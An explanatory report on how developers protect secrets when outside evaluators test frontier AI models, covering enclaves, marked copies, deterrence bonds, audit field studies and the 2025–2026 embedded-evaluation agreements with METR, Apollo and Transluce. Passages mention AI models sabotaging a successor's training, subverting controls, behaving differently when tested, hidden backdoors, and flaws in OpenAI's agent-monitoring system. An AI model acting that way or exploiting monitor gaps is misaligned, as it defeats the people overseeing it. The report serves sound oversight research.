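OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small 2024 trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. The trial showed that the system's parts could work together, but neither side used confidential material.

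*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests run in 2026 on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In one, the nonprofit AVERI used questions on weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. They came from a reserve that no model had ever processed and belonged to MLCommons, an industry body that publishes AI benchmarks. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the questions, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Google couldn't see the model's responses either, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

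These pilots are good evidence that a large developer and outside evaluators will trust an enclave with real secrets, but much weaker evidence that the secrets were safe. Trask and colleagues don't report scores or the number of questions, and they don't describe any attempt to break the system. They also admit that rebuilding the model's software from public components would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted.

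Google also ran the cloud service and the service that verified the enclave's software. AVERI therefore had to place extra trust in the company it was hiding its questions from. Researchers have broken hardware isolation in experiments, so an enclave reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't eliminate it.

The safeguards seem to add little computing overhead. Trask and colleagues cite an NVIDIA figure of less than 5 per cent but didn't measure it themselves. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that changes to software and settings could remove most of the slowdown on newer chips. Legal agreements and code review were the main source of delay. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on research to inform voluntary standards, which might reduce this delay.

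### Marked copies

Most of the useful evidence on marked copies comes from real leaks. UK Biobank uses different participant codes for each project, so it could usually tell which project the data on sale came from. The markers in Microsoft's leaked code identified only Microsoft. Hurel and colleagues recommend watermarking a model's outputs to deter theft of the model, but they don't test this.

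A developer can mark each copy of a written report by varying its wording. Suppose it sends a report to ten evaluators, and 20 of the sentences each have two equally good versions, chosen at random for each copy. If a newspaper quotes a passage containing five of those sentences, the chance that any given innocent evaluator's copy matches is 1 in 32, and the chance that at least one of the nine innocent evaluators has a matching copy is about one in four. If the passage contains ten of them, the chance of at least one innocent match falls below 1 per cent. A short quotation can therefore narrow the search, but a developer that took an evaluator's bond on the strength of one could easily punish the wrong evaluator.

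A leaker can remove identifying marks by paraphrasing, and two recipients who compare their copies can find many of them. A mark identifies a copy, not the person who leaked it, so if attackers steal an honest evaluator's copy, the marks will point to that evaluator. Numbers are especially hard to mark, because giving each recipient slightly different figures would make some of the safety evidence wrong.

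### Matching safeguards to the depth of access

Charnock and colleagues divide evaluators' access into three levels. Hurel and colleagues use the same levels and suggest safeguards for each kind of risk. The table combines the two.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | Quality of the evaluation | What could leak | Suitable safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Question the model and read its answers | Finds obvious dangers | Enough answers to train an imitation | Expiring accounts, review of query patterns |
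| Grey-box | Also see probabilities behind the answers and train the model further on chosen data | Finds more hidden abilities and weaknesses | Details of the model's design and ways around its safeguards | Access through the developer's servers, isolated copies for further training |
| White-box | Inspect and change the model's internals, and see detailed information on its training | Probably the most accurate | The model itself, or the knowledge to build a similar one | Enclaves, work on site, systems that block export |

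Hurel and colleagues rate training data as a high risk for accidental exposure and for helping someone build a similar model. They rate ordinary questioning as a low risk on both counts but a high risk for helping someone bypass a model's safeguards, so even the shallowest access needs some protection. For these ratings, Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, in a project supported by Google. They call the ratings indicative and say that data from real evaluations should be used to refine them.

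Safeguards also take time, which evaluators often lack. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the independent evaluator Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. The proposed order for inspecting OpenAI's source code required five business days' notice to use a supervised room. The same requirement would take up a quarter of a 20-day evaluation and all of a one-week evaluation.

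A developer could avoid some of these drawbacks by giving shallower access, but this would weaken the evaluation. Questioning a model has proved unreliable on its own for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that change the model's behaviour. Charnock and colleagues think some backdoors would remain very hard to find even with the full training data. Deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline, because seeing the probabilities behind a model's answers lets evaluators reach a reliable result with fewer questions. Extra documents help less, since evaluators may not have time to read them.

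### Effects on the deterrence condition

These safeguards can change the gain from misuse (G), the chance of detection (d) or the chance of attribution (a), although none of them stops a person from remembering an idea.

| Safeguard | Gain | Detection | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised rooms and devices | Lower, because the recipient leaves without files | Higher for attempts to copy | Higher if logs show who read what |
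| Secure environment with output checks | Lower, because only checked results leave | Higher for attempts to export records | Higher if nobody shares a login |
| Query-only access | Lowest, because the recipient sees only answers | Higher for suspicious series of queries | Higher if the system records who asked what |
| Marked copies | Unchanged | Little change | Higher for exact copies, unchanged for paraphrases |

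In the running example, the evaluator could gain $2 million, the chance of punishment is one in five and the necessary bond is $7 million. Suppose the developer makes the evaluator work in a supervised room, and a rival would pay only $1 million for advice the evaluator gave from memory. If the chance of punishment stayed the same, the necessary bond would fall to $2 million. If the developer instead used marked copies that doubled the chance of attribution, the bond would also fall to $2 million.

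But advice from memory also leaves less evidence than a copied file. If moving the work into the supervised room cut the chance of punishment from one in five to one in ten, the bond would have to be $7 million again. Query-only access reduces this problem because evaluators have less to remember, but it also gives them less evidence about the model's risks.

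## Field studies of audits, fines and bonds

The bonds calculated so far work only if recipients respond to audits and penalties roughly as the deterrence condition predicts. Economists have tested how people and firms respond in places where they could count breaches, including polluting factories, day-care centres and oil fields. Leaks are much harder to count, so some of these findings apply to conditional disclosure better than others.

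### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. Before the experiment described here, auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the samples, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

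The formal penalties for cheating were severe. The regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate and void its reports on other factories, but hardly anyone checked the auditors' work.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help. They moved a random half of all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to the new system for two years. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors booked their visits in advance, which gave plants time to clean up for the day, but the repeat visits were unannounced.

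In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to their accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

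The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in 20. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one. Their honesty therefore depended on the system, and the improvement didn't come merely from better firms joining the new one. About three in ten plants filed no report in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated fall in false reports from 23 percentage points to 19.

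Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings cut the estimated difference to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, a change that could easily be due to chance.

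How the regulator punished violations probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant slightly exceeded the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Honest reports therefore gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up, while most of the others had little to fear from them.

### Which part of the package worked

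The experiment made all four changes at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Auditors may have become more honest because plants could no longer replace them, because the fee now covered the work, because someone might repeat their measurements, or because accurate reports earned them more money. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Repeat measurements give auditors little reason to be honest if plants still prefer to hire lenient ones, and without checks, auditors could take a higher fee and still report dishonestly.

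Only the accuracy bonus started at a different time from the other changes. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to reports under the old one. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers didn't randomly assign auditors to it, so another change at the start of that year could have caused the jump.

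Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300 per plant. They warn that the results might weaken over time if the people who repeat the measurements start colluding with the auditors.

For AI evaluation, the study is most useful as evidence about suppression. An evaluator that a developer chooses and pays has the same reason to please its client as the Gujarati auditors had. Paying evaluators from a central fund and assigning them at random would weaken that incentive, but this would be harder to arrange than it was in Gujarat. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part there each year, all trained to take the same standard measurements, whereas few organisations can test an advanced AI model for dangerous abilities. Changing evaluators often would also let more people read a developer's secrets. Duflo and colleagues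 suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and these would also limit how many people read the secrets.

The study is weaker evidence about leaks. A second measurement could expose a false reading because the plant was usually still polluting ten days later. An inspector can similarly check whether an evaluator deleted its files or let two people share a login, but can't check later what an employee told a rival in conversation.

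The accuracy bonus suggests that audits of recipients could matter more if their results led automatically to consequences. England's health service found hundreds of breaches by recipients of its data and withdrew access from none of them. In Gujarat, a formula set auditors' pay according to the results of the checks, so nobody had to decide whether an auditor deserved punishment. The difference between the best and worst pay was only about $350 per audit. If the bonus caused the jump in reported pollution, then a modest automatic consequence can change conduct even when a severe penalty that nobody expects to be imposed does not.

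### A small fine in Haifa

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a field study at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents had to collect their children by four in the afternoon. The contract didn't mention what would happen if parents came late, and in practice a teacher stayed behind with the child. The researchers counted late collections for four weeks. Six centres, chosen at random, then began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. They dropped the fine after 12 weeks without explanation.

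| Late collections per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres that introduced the fine, and it stayed high after they dropped it.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is right. One is that the fine suggested to parents that the centre was lenient. When the contract didn't specify a penalty for lateness, a parent who often came late had to worry that the centre might do something drastic, such as expel the child. A centre that responded with a 10-shekel fine seemed unlikely to do anything worse. Parents tested this over several weeks, found that nothing else happened, and came late more often. When the fine ended, they still believed the centre was lenient,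 so they had no reason to become more cautious.

The other explanation is that the fine changed how parents saw the teacher's extra time. They had seen it as a favour that they shouldn't abuse, and now they saw it as a service they could buy as much of as they liked without feeling guilty. At 10 shekels it was also cheap, since a babysitter in Israel then charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The final weeks are harder to explain this way, because the service was free again and the old restraint should have returned. Gneezy and Rustichini have to assume further that people who have once seen something as a commodity continue to do so.

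They don't claim that every fine has this effect, and they accept that a large enough one would reduce lateness.

### Doubts about the day-care study

The study is well known but small, and its two versions differ slightly. In a draft with the same title, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) reported on 11 centres, seven of which had introduced the fine. One of those seven, which is missing from the published table, barely changed, averaging 6.25 late collections a week before the fine and 6.3 during it. According to the published article, two of the original 12 centres had incomplete records, but the draft mentions only one. Including the missing centre would still leave an increase from about 7.8 late collections a week to 14.9, so the main result doesn't depend on its omission.

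In a passage quoted by Econlib, the economist Ariel Rubinstein wrote that he found it hard to believe the experiment could have been carried out as described. He also complained that behavioural economists accept surprising results too readily. In later survey experiments that described a similar day-care centre, respondents said that a fine would make them come late less often. But people may not behave as they predict in a survey when a meeting actually runs over.

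A real fine in a French town had the opposite effect from the one in Haifa. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which began fining parents in January 2013 for collecting their children late from its 32 after-school centres. Late collections fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of almost 40 per cent.

The town had prepared its fine more carefully, consulting parents beforehand and explaining how lateness affected the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin credit these features for the result, but the town introduced them together and had no centres without the fine for comparison. Lateness was also rarer there to begin with, at about 0.6 per cent of collections, compared with nearly 5 per cent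 in Haifa.

The possibility of exclusion fits the explanation based on information particularly well, because a parent in Asnières couldn't conclude that the fine was the worst that could happen.

A fine in a confidentiality contract could encourage breaches, as the Haifa fine encouraged late pickups. About 700 institutions never confirmed to UK Biobank that they had deleted its data. If a custodian charged $5,000 for failing to confirm, a university that had feared losing access might decide that paying was a reasonable price for keeping a useful dataset. A contract can reduce this risk by stating that payment doesn't buy permission and that exclusion and other remedies still apply.

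The risk that a fine makes a breach seem acceptable is probably smaller for serious breaches. An evaluator that sells a developer's training methods to a rival knows this is wrong and possibly criminal, and few people would think a contractual payment made it acceptable. But detection matters more for such breaches than it did in Haifa, where teachers saw every late parent and the fine was certain. If punishment is unlikely, even a large contractual penalty can be too small to deter a breach.

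### Texas oil producers

An oil or gas company has to plug its wells when they stop producing, because an abandoned well can leak methane or contaminate drinking water. A small producer can avoid this cost by taking the profits while its wells produce and then going bankrupt. This is the judgment-proof problem that Shavell described. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, Texas tried to solve it with a 2001 law that made producers buy private coverage, in effect a bond, for damage they couldn't pay for from their own assets.

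Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the state's records to study how producers responded. Small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially, and these firms produced less. Most of the production they gave up moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production ended altogether, and Boomhower thinks it may have been doing more harm than good.

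This study is the best evidence in this section that making firms put money behind an obligation can change their conduct. But Texas didn't choose at random which firms had to comply, and the study relies partly on comparing small producers with large ones. Anything else that affected small producers differently at the time could distort that comparison. The requirement also affected the large producers, because they took over some of the small firms' business.

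A bond requirement can improve an industry's average record by making firms more careful or by pushing out those that can't get cover. Boomhower studied firms' exit as well as their output, and checked survival and new entry in an online appendix. Whether firms improve or leave matters a great deal for AI evaluation. In Texas, larger producers could take over the wells, and they happened to have better records. If a bond drove out university groups and small nonprofits, there might be nobody to replace them. The remaining organisations would be richer but not necessarily more discreet.

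### Bonds that were too small

The US government has required bonds from oil and gas producers on federal land for decades, but for most of that time the bonds were far too small. According to GAO, the minimum was $10,000 for all of a company's wells on one lease, $25,000 for all its wells in a state and $150,000 for all its wells nationwide. The Bureau of Land Management, the agency that holds the bonds, had not raised these amounts in more than 60 years.

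The minimums also ignored how many wells a company had and how deep they were. In 2019, GAO concluded that about 84 per cent of the bonds were probably too low to pay for the clean-up, as reported in Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report urges BLM to increase bonds for onshore federal leases*. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a group that campaigns for higher bonds, says GAO found an average bond of $2,122 per well and compares this with an average clean-up cost of $71,000.

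A company with 50 wells in one state might post the minimum bond of $25,000. Cleaning up the wells would cost about $3.5 million at the average price, more than 140 times what the company would lose by abandoning them. The bond therefore gives it almost no reason to clean them up, even though the government would know exactly which wells it had abandoned.

GAO reports that between July 2017 and April 2019 the Bureau identified 89 new orphaned wells, which companies had abandoned and which the Bureau might have to clean up because the companies' bonds were too small. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Oil Well Bonds Won’t Cover Cleanup Costs, GAO Says* (2019) put the Bureau's possible cleanup costs at $46 million.

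Wells on tribal land have similar problems. GAO's *Oil and Gas* reports that offices of the Bureau of Indian Affairs generally set bonds at the legal minimum, which many officials thought too low to cover plugging and cleaning up a typical well. The Bureau had no readily available record of bond amounts or of claims against them, so it didn't know whether its bonds were large enough or how often it had to use them.

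The Bureau of Land Management raised its minimum bond amounts for oil and gas leases in 2024. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* says that the new amounts have applied to new leases since June 2024 and that bonds for existing individual leases must reach them by June 2027. But a rule proposed in June 2026 would bring back the old minimums of $10,000 for a single-lease bond and $25,000 for a statewide bond.

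These shortfalls show how easily a bond becomes a formality. Federal officials knew roughly what clean-up cost, yet inflation still eroded the value of the bonds for decades. Evaluators would also want to keep their bonds low, and a developer that wanted larger ones would have no standard repair cost to justify them.

### How a surety works

A company that doesn't want to tie up its own cash can pay a surety, usually an insurance company, to guarantee its promise. For example, an oil producer pays the surety a premium, and the surety promises the government a fixed sum if the producer fails to plug its wells. If the government makes a claim, the surety verifies that the producer broke its obligation and then pays. The surety can then pursue the producer for the whole amount plus its legal costs, as the insurance broker Higginbotham's *Oil and Gas Bonds* explains.

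That right to reimbursement makes a surety bond different from ordinary insurance, such as car insurance, which protects the person who buys it. The bond protects the government from the producer who buys it, and the producer still owes the money. The surety bears the loss only if the producer can't pay.

The surety therefore wants to know how likely the producer is to cause damage and whether it could pay for that damage. In Texas, according to the American Economic Association, insurers set premiums based on a driller's ability to cover environmental costs and its safety record. A careless driller with little money pays more than a careful, well-funded one, or may find nobody willing to cover it. The state benefits from this screening without having to do it.

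A surety could also protect an honest evaluator from false claims, because it has to pay first and so has a reason to ask for proof. But if the evaluator can afford to reimburse the surety in full, the surety may find it easier to pay a doubtful claim and bill the evaluator.

### Why secrecy is harder to insure

Cleaning up wells is a good fit for surety bonds because the surety can answer the important questions about a well by visiting it. The same questions are much harder to answer about a secret.

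| | Plugging a well | Keeping a secret |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a breach? | An inspector can see whether the well is plugged | A copied file leaves the original in place, and a conversation may leave no trace |
| Who is responsible? | Usually the company that held the lease | Possibly any of the people who read the file |
| How much is the loss? | About $20,000 to $145,000 per well, by GAO's estimate | It depends on who learned the secret and what they did with it |
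| Can money repair it? | Yes, by paying someone else to plug the well | No, because a rival can't unlearn what it knows |
| When does the obligation end? | When the company has cleaned up the site | When the secret no longer matters, which may be years later |

(Taxpayers for Common Sense, which reports GAO's range, adds that some federal wells have cost as much as $200,000.)

Hidden breaches also make it hard to set a premium. A surety can use a driller's record of oil spills, but an evaluator's clean record is much weaker evidence of good conduct. If only one misuse in five is discovered, an evaluator that has misused secrets three times still has about an even chance of a clean record. If it does, the surety would have to charge it nearly the same premium as an evaluator that had kept every promise, so honest evaluators would pay part of the cost of insuring dishonest ones.

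The surety could charge every evaluator more to cover the possible loss, but it would have little basis for setting the amount. Oil insurers know what it has cost to plug many wells. Serious leaks from AI evaluators are rare or rarely discovered, and the harm to a developer could range from a few awkward headlines to the loss of its lead over a competitor. A cautious surety might refuse to cover secrecy, or ask the evaluator to deposit most of the money as security. An evaluator that had to deposit that much would save little by using a surety.

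A surety could more easily price and cover specific duties whose performance an auditor can verify, such as an evaluator's duty to encrypt its files, have a second person check each report and delete the records by a certain date.

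## AI developers' agreements with outside evaluators, 2025–2026

An auditor could verify some of the duties that AI developers already impose on evaluators. For example, OpenAI has required evaluators to work on its devices and leave them in the building. In 2026, developers and evaluators began to publish the main terms of their agreements, so outsiders can compare what each evaluator may see and report.

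### Why evaluators moved inside

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as tests of the company's advanced models that would confirm its safety claims or add evidence to them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release.

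Apollo, a research organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, thinks this is inadequate. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

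Giving evaluators earlier access makes secrecy harder, because it can expose a model's training records, partly trained versions and monitoring systems, which a rival would normally never see. Testing a finished model exposes less, since customers will soon be able to query it anyway.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face break-in on site. They initially had two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. A short visit can therefore weaken a report even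 if the developer redacts nothing.

METR (2026) disclosed OpenAI's influence on its report about the incident. It mentioned redactions and something the parties couldn't agree on how to describe. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to other feedback from OpenAI. A rule about redactions wouldn't cover changes like these, because they remove no information. But a change of emphasis can make a serious finding look minor, and readers can allow for that only if the evaluator discloses it.

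OpenAI published its own report on the same incident, drawing partly on the investigation. METR had not seen that report before it was published, and METR's work did not include confirming its claims. Readers could easily have assumed that METR had endorsed both reports.

### The pilot of July and August

METR and Redwood also tested a deeper form of access at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. The researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

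OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions, although they could in some earlier evaluations. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that METR did say OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. Readers therefore knew that something was missing but could not judge whether it mattered.

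There is good reason to keep most of such a report private, because describing an unrepaired monitoring flaw could help an attacker or an AI agent exploit it. That reason weakens once the company has repaired the flaw, and it doesn't justify stopping evaluators from saying how much the company removed. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

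In October, Anthropic announced that it would give METR staff "employee-like access", including hardware, office space and internal tools. According to The Wall Street Journal, Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the models' architecture.

Excluding whole categories of information means that an engineer can answer most questions without asking a manager first, and readers know in advance one kind of evidence that METR probably didn't see. But the exclusion applies even when a design matters a great deal to safety.

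### OpenAI's four agreements in November

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

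Apollo is to examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. METR may set its own priorities within that run and sample versions of the model, records of the model's behaviour and the monitors' findings. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another test of the monitoring system.

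The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies how models work internally. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked more like contract work than an independent assessment. The work may well improve safety, but it gives the public less evidence about whether OpenAI is safe.

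The table compares the two arrangements from the summer with the two November agreements whose terms are best known.

| | Hugging Face investigation | Summer pilot | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six days on site | Code, documents and some technical staff, for three weeks | Selected models, training data and records, for four months | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts, for six weeks |
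| What OpenAI may withhold | Not reported | Not reported | Information it can't provide for technical reasons, or that raises security or intellectual property concerns | Any extra access that Transluce requests |
| Publication | Detailed report | Broad summary | Two reports | One report, covering released models only |
| Redaction | OpenAI redacted the report and commented on the text | OpenAI could redact sensitive information | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
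| Right to tell readers about redactions | METR mentioned them in its report | No independent right | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| Sanction for misuse | None reported | None reported | None reported | None named |

The November agreements allow much more work than the summer investigation did. Apollo's six people could work up to 24 person-months over four months, whereas three investigators spent at most 18 person-days on site after the Hugging Face attack.

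None of these agreements gives evaluators employee-like access. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, as Mother Jones noted. Mowshowitz seems right both to have welcomed the agreements, because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and the evaluators were credible, and to have concluded that they didn't fulfil Altman's pledge.

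The most serious restriction on Transluce is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Apollo's main argument for embedded evaluation is that some of the worst risks arise before a model is released, and the ban covers those unreleased models. Transluce can still give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI provides computing power, devices and a workspace. The lack of payment removes one of the pressures that made auditors in Gujarat report falsely. Another pressure remains, because OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and will decide whether to agree to the larger assessment that both sides intend for early 2027.

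### Apollo's terms

Apollo's assessment has two stages and covers four claims about OpenAI's models:

- Training didn't give them a reason to subvert OpenAI's controls.
- Demanding tests don't lead them to do so.
- They haven't tried to do so during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected public and unreleased models, including versions saved during training. Apollo would also see relevant training data, test results, behaviour flagged by monitors, and records of changes to the training. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch article. OpenAI also agreed not to conceal data merely because it could be unfavourable.

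OpenAI selects which of its employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest others. If an employee OpenAI hasn't selected approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo can publish information from those interviews with employees only if OpenAI attests to it, meaning OpenAI formally states that it is true, or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

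The rule has a legitimate purpose, because employees misremember things, guess about other teams' work and pass on rumours, and a company shouldn't have to see such claims published as findings. But it also gives OpenAI a veto over testimony that no document supports. For example, if an employee remembered a manager telling the team in a corridor to ignore a warning, Apollo would probably have no other evidence of it.

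The rule against redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable is an improvement on METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the review. The rule doesn't protect unfavourable evidence that is also confidential, and OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Readers would then see the conclusion but have to trust Apollo that the evidence supports it.

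Under Apollo's published terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI "may request" redactions, wording that leaves unclear whether Apollo can refuse. Someone must also decide whether OpenAI wants a passage removed because it is confidential or because it is embarrassing. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, accusing it of putting growth ahead of safety, so OpenAI's lawyers have another reason to want damaging passages removed.

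Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for the organisation's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, and describes this right as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo may already have used it. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered the access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. The article quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If the report is accurate, the right is useful in practice, since few confidentiality agreements let a recipient complain publicly while the work is still under way.

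### How a reader would learn that evidence is missing

If an OpenAI employee told Apollo that the monitoring system was off for a weekend while a model was in internal use, that would undermine the claim that models haven't attempted subversion, because nobody would have seen an attempt that weekend.

| What happens | What Apollo may publish | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo finds logs that show the gap, and OpenAI doesn't object | The gap and the logs | There was a gap, with proof |
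| Apollo finds the logs, and OpenAI has them redacted as confidential | Its conclusion and the effect of the redaction | There was a gap, on Apollo's word |
| Apollo finds no logs, and OpenAI attests to the gap | The gap | There was a gap, on OpenAI's word |
| Apollo finds no logs, and OpenAI declines to attest | OpenAI's refusal and how it limits the conclusion | Something about this claim is unresolved |
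| The employee isn't on the approved list, and drops the matter when Apollo has to involve OpenAI | The general limit on interviews | Nothing about the gap |
| OpenAI withholds the logs, and nobody mentions the gap | The general limits on access | Nothing about the gap |

(In the second case, OpenAI might argue that the gap itself is confidential. Apollo could then publish only a vaguer conclusion.)

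Apollo's rights are most useful in the cases in the middle of the table, where Apollo knows what it is missing. They help least in the last two cases, because an evaluator can't report that evidence is missing if it doesn't know the evidence exists. Wider access to employees would reduce this problem, since employees often know which records exist.

A reader also has to interpret refusals, since OpenAI might decline an attestation because it has something to hide, because the employee was wrong, because checking would take too long or because the answer would reveal a secret. Suppose that half of all such requests concern something true and damaging, and that OpenAI declines 90 per cent of those. If it declines only 30 per cent of the others, a refusal raises the chance that the information is true and damaging from 50 to 75 per cent. If it declines 80 per cent of the others, a reader learns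 almost nothing from a refusal, because the chance rises only to about 53 per cent.

A developer that wanted to hide bad news could therefore refuse often, so that no single refusal looked suspicious. Publishing the number of requests and refusals would help readers notice this. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It will also describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make its report easier to compare with others.

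### What evaluators want

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer and publish the results. It warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

Starting from specific claims can also make confidentiality easier to maintain. An evaluator testing whether monitors detect deception needs the monitors' records, but perhaps not the full list of training data. But a developer can also use this approach to avoid damaging findings, by agreeing only to narrow claims. If a claim concerns one part of one model's training, an evaluator can confirm it and still know very little about whether the company is safe.

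METR argued in October that outsiders running independent experiments would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. Escorts, company devices and a list of approved interviewees would make it hard to provide such access or to run the unobserved tests that Brundage and colleagues recommend. A developer could at least forbid its security staff from telling its researchers which tests the evaluators run.

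Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. This fits the last two rows of the table, where the evaluator doesn't know what to ask for.

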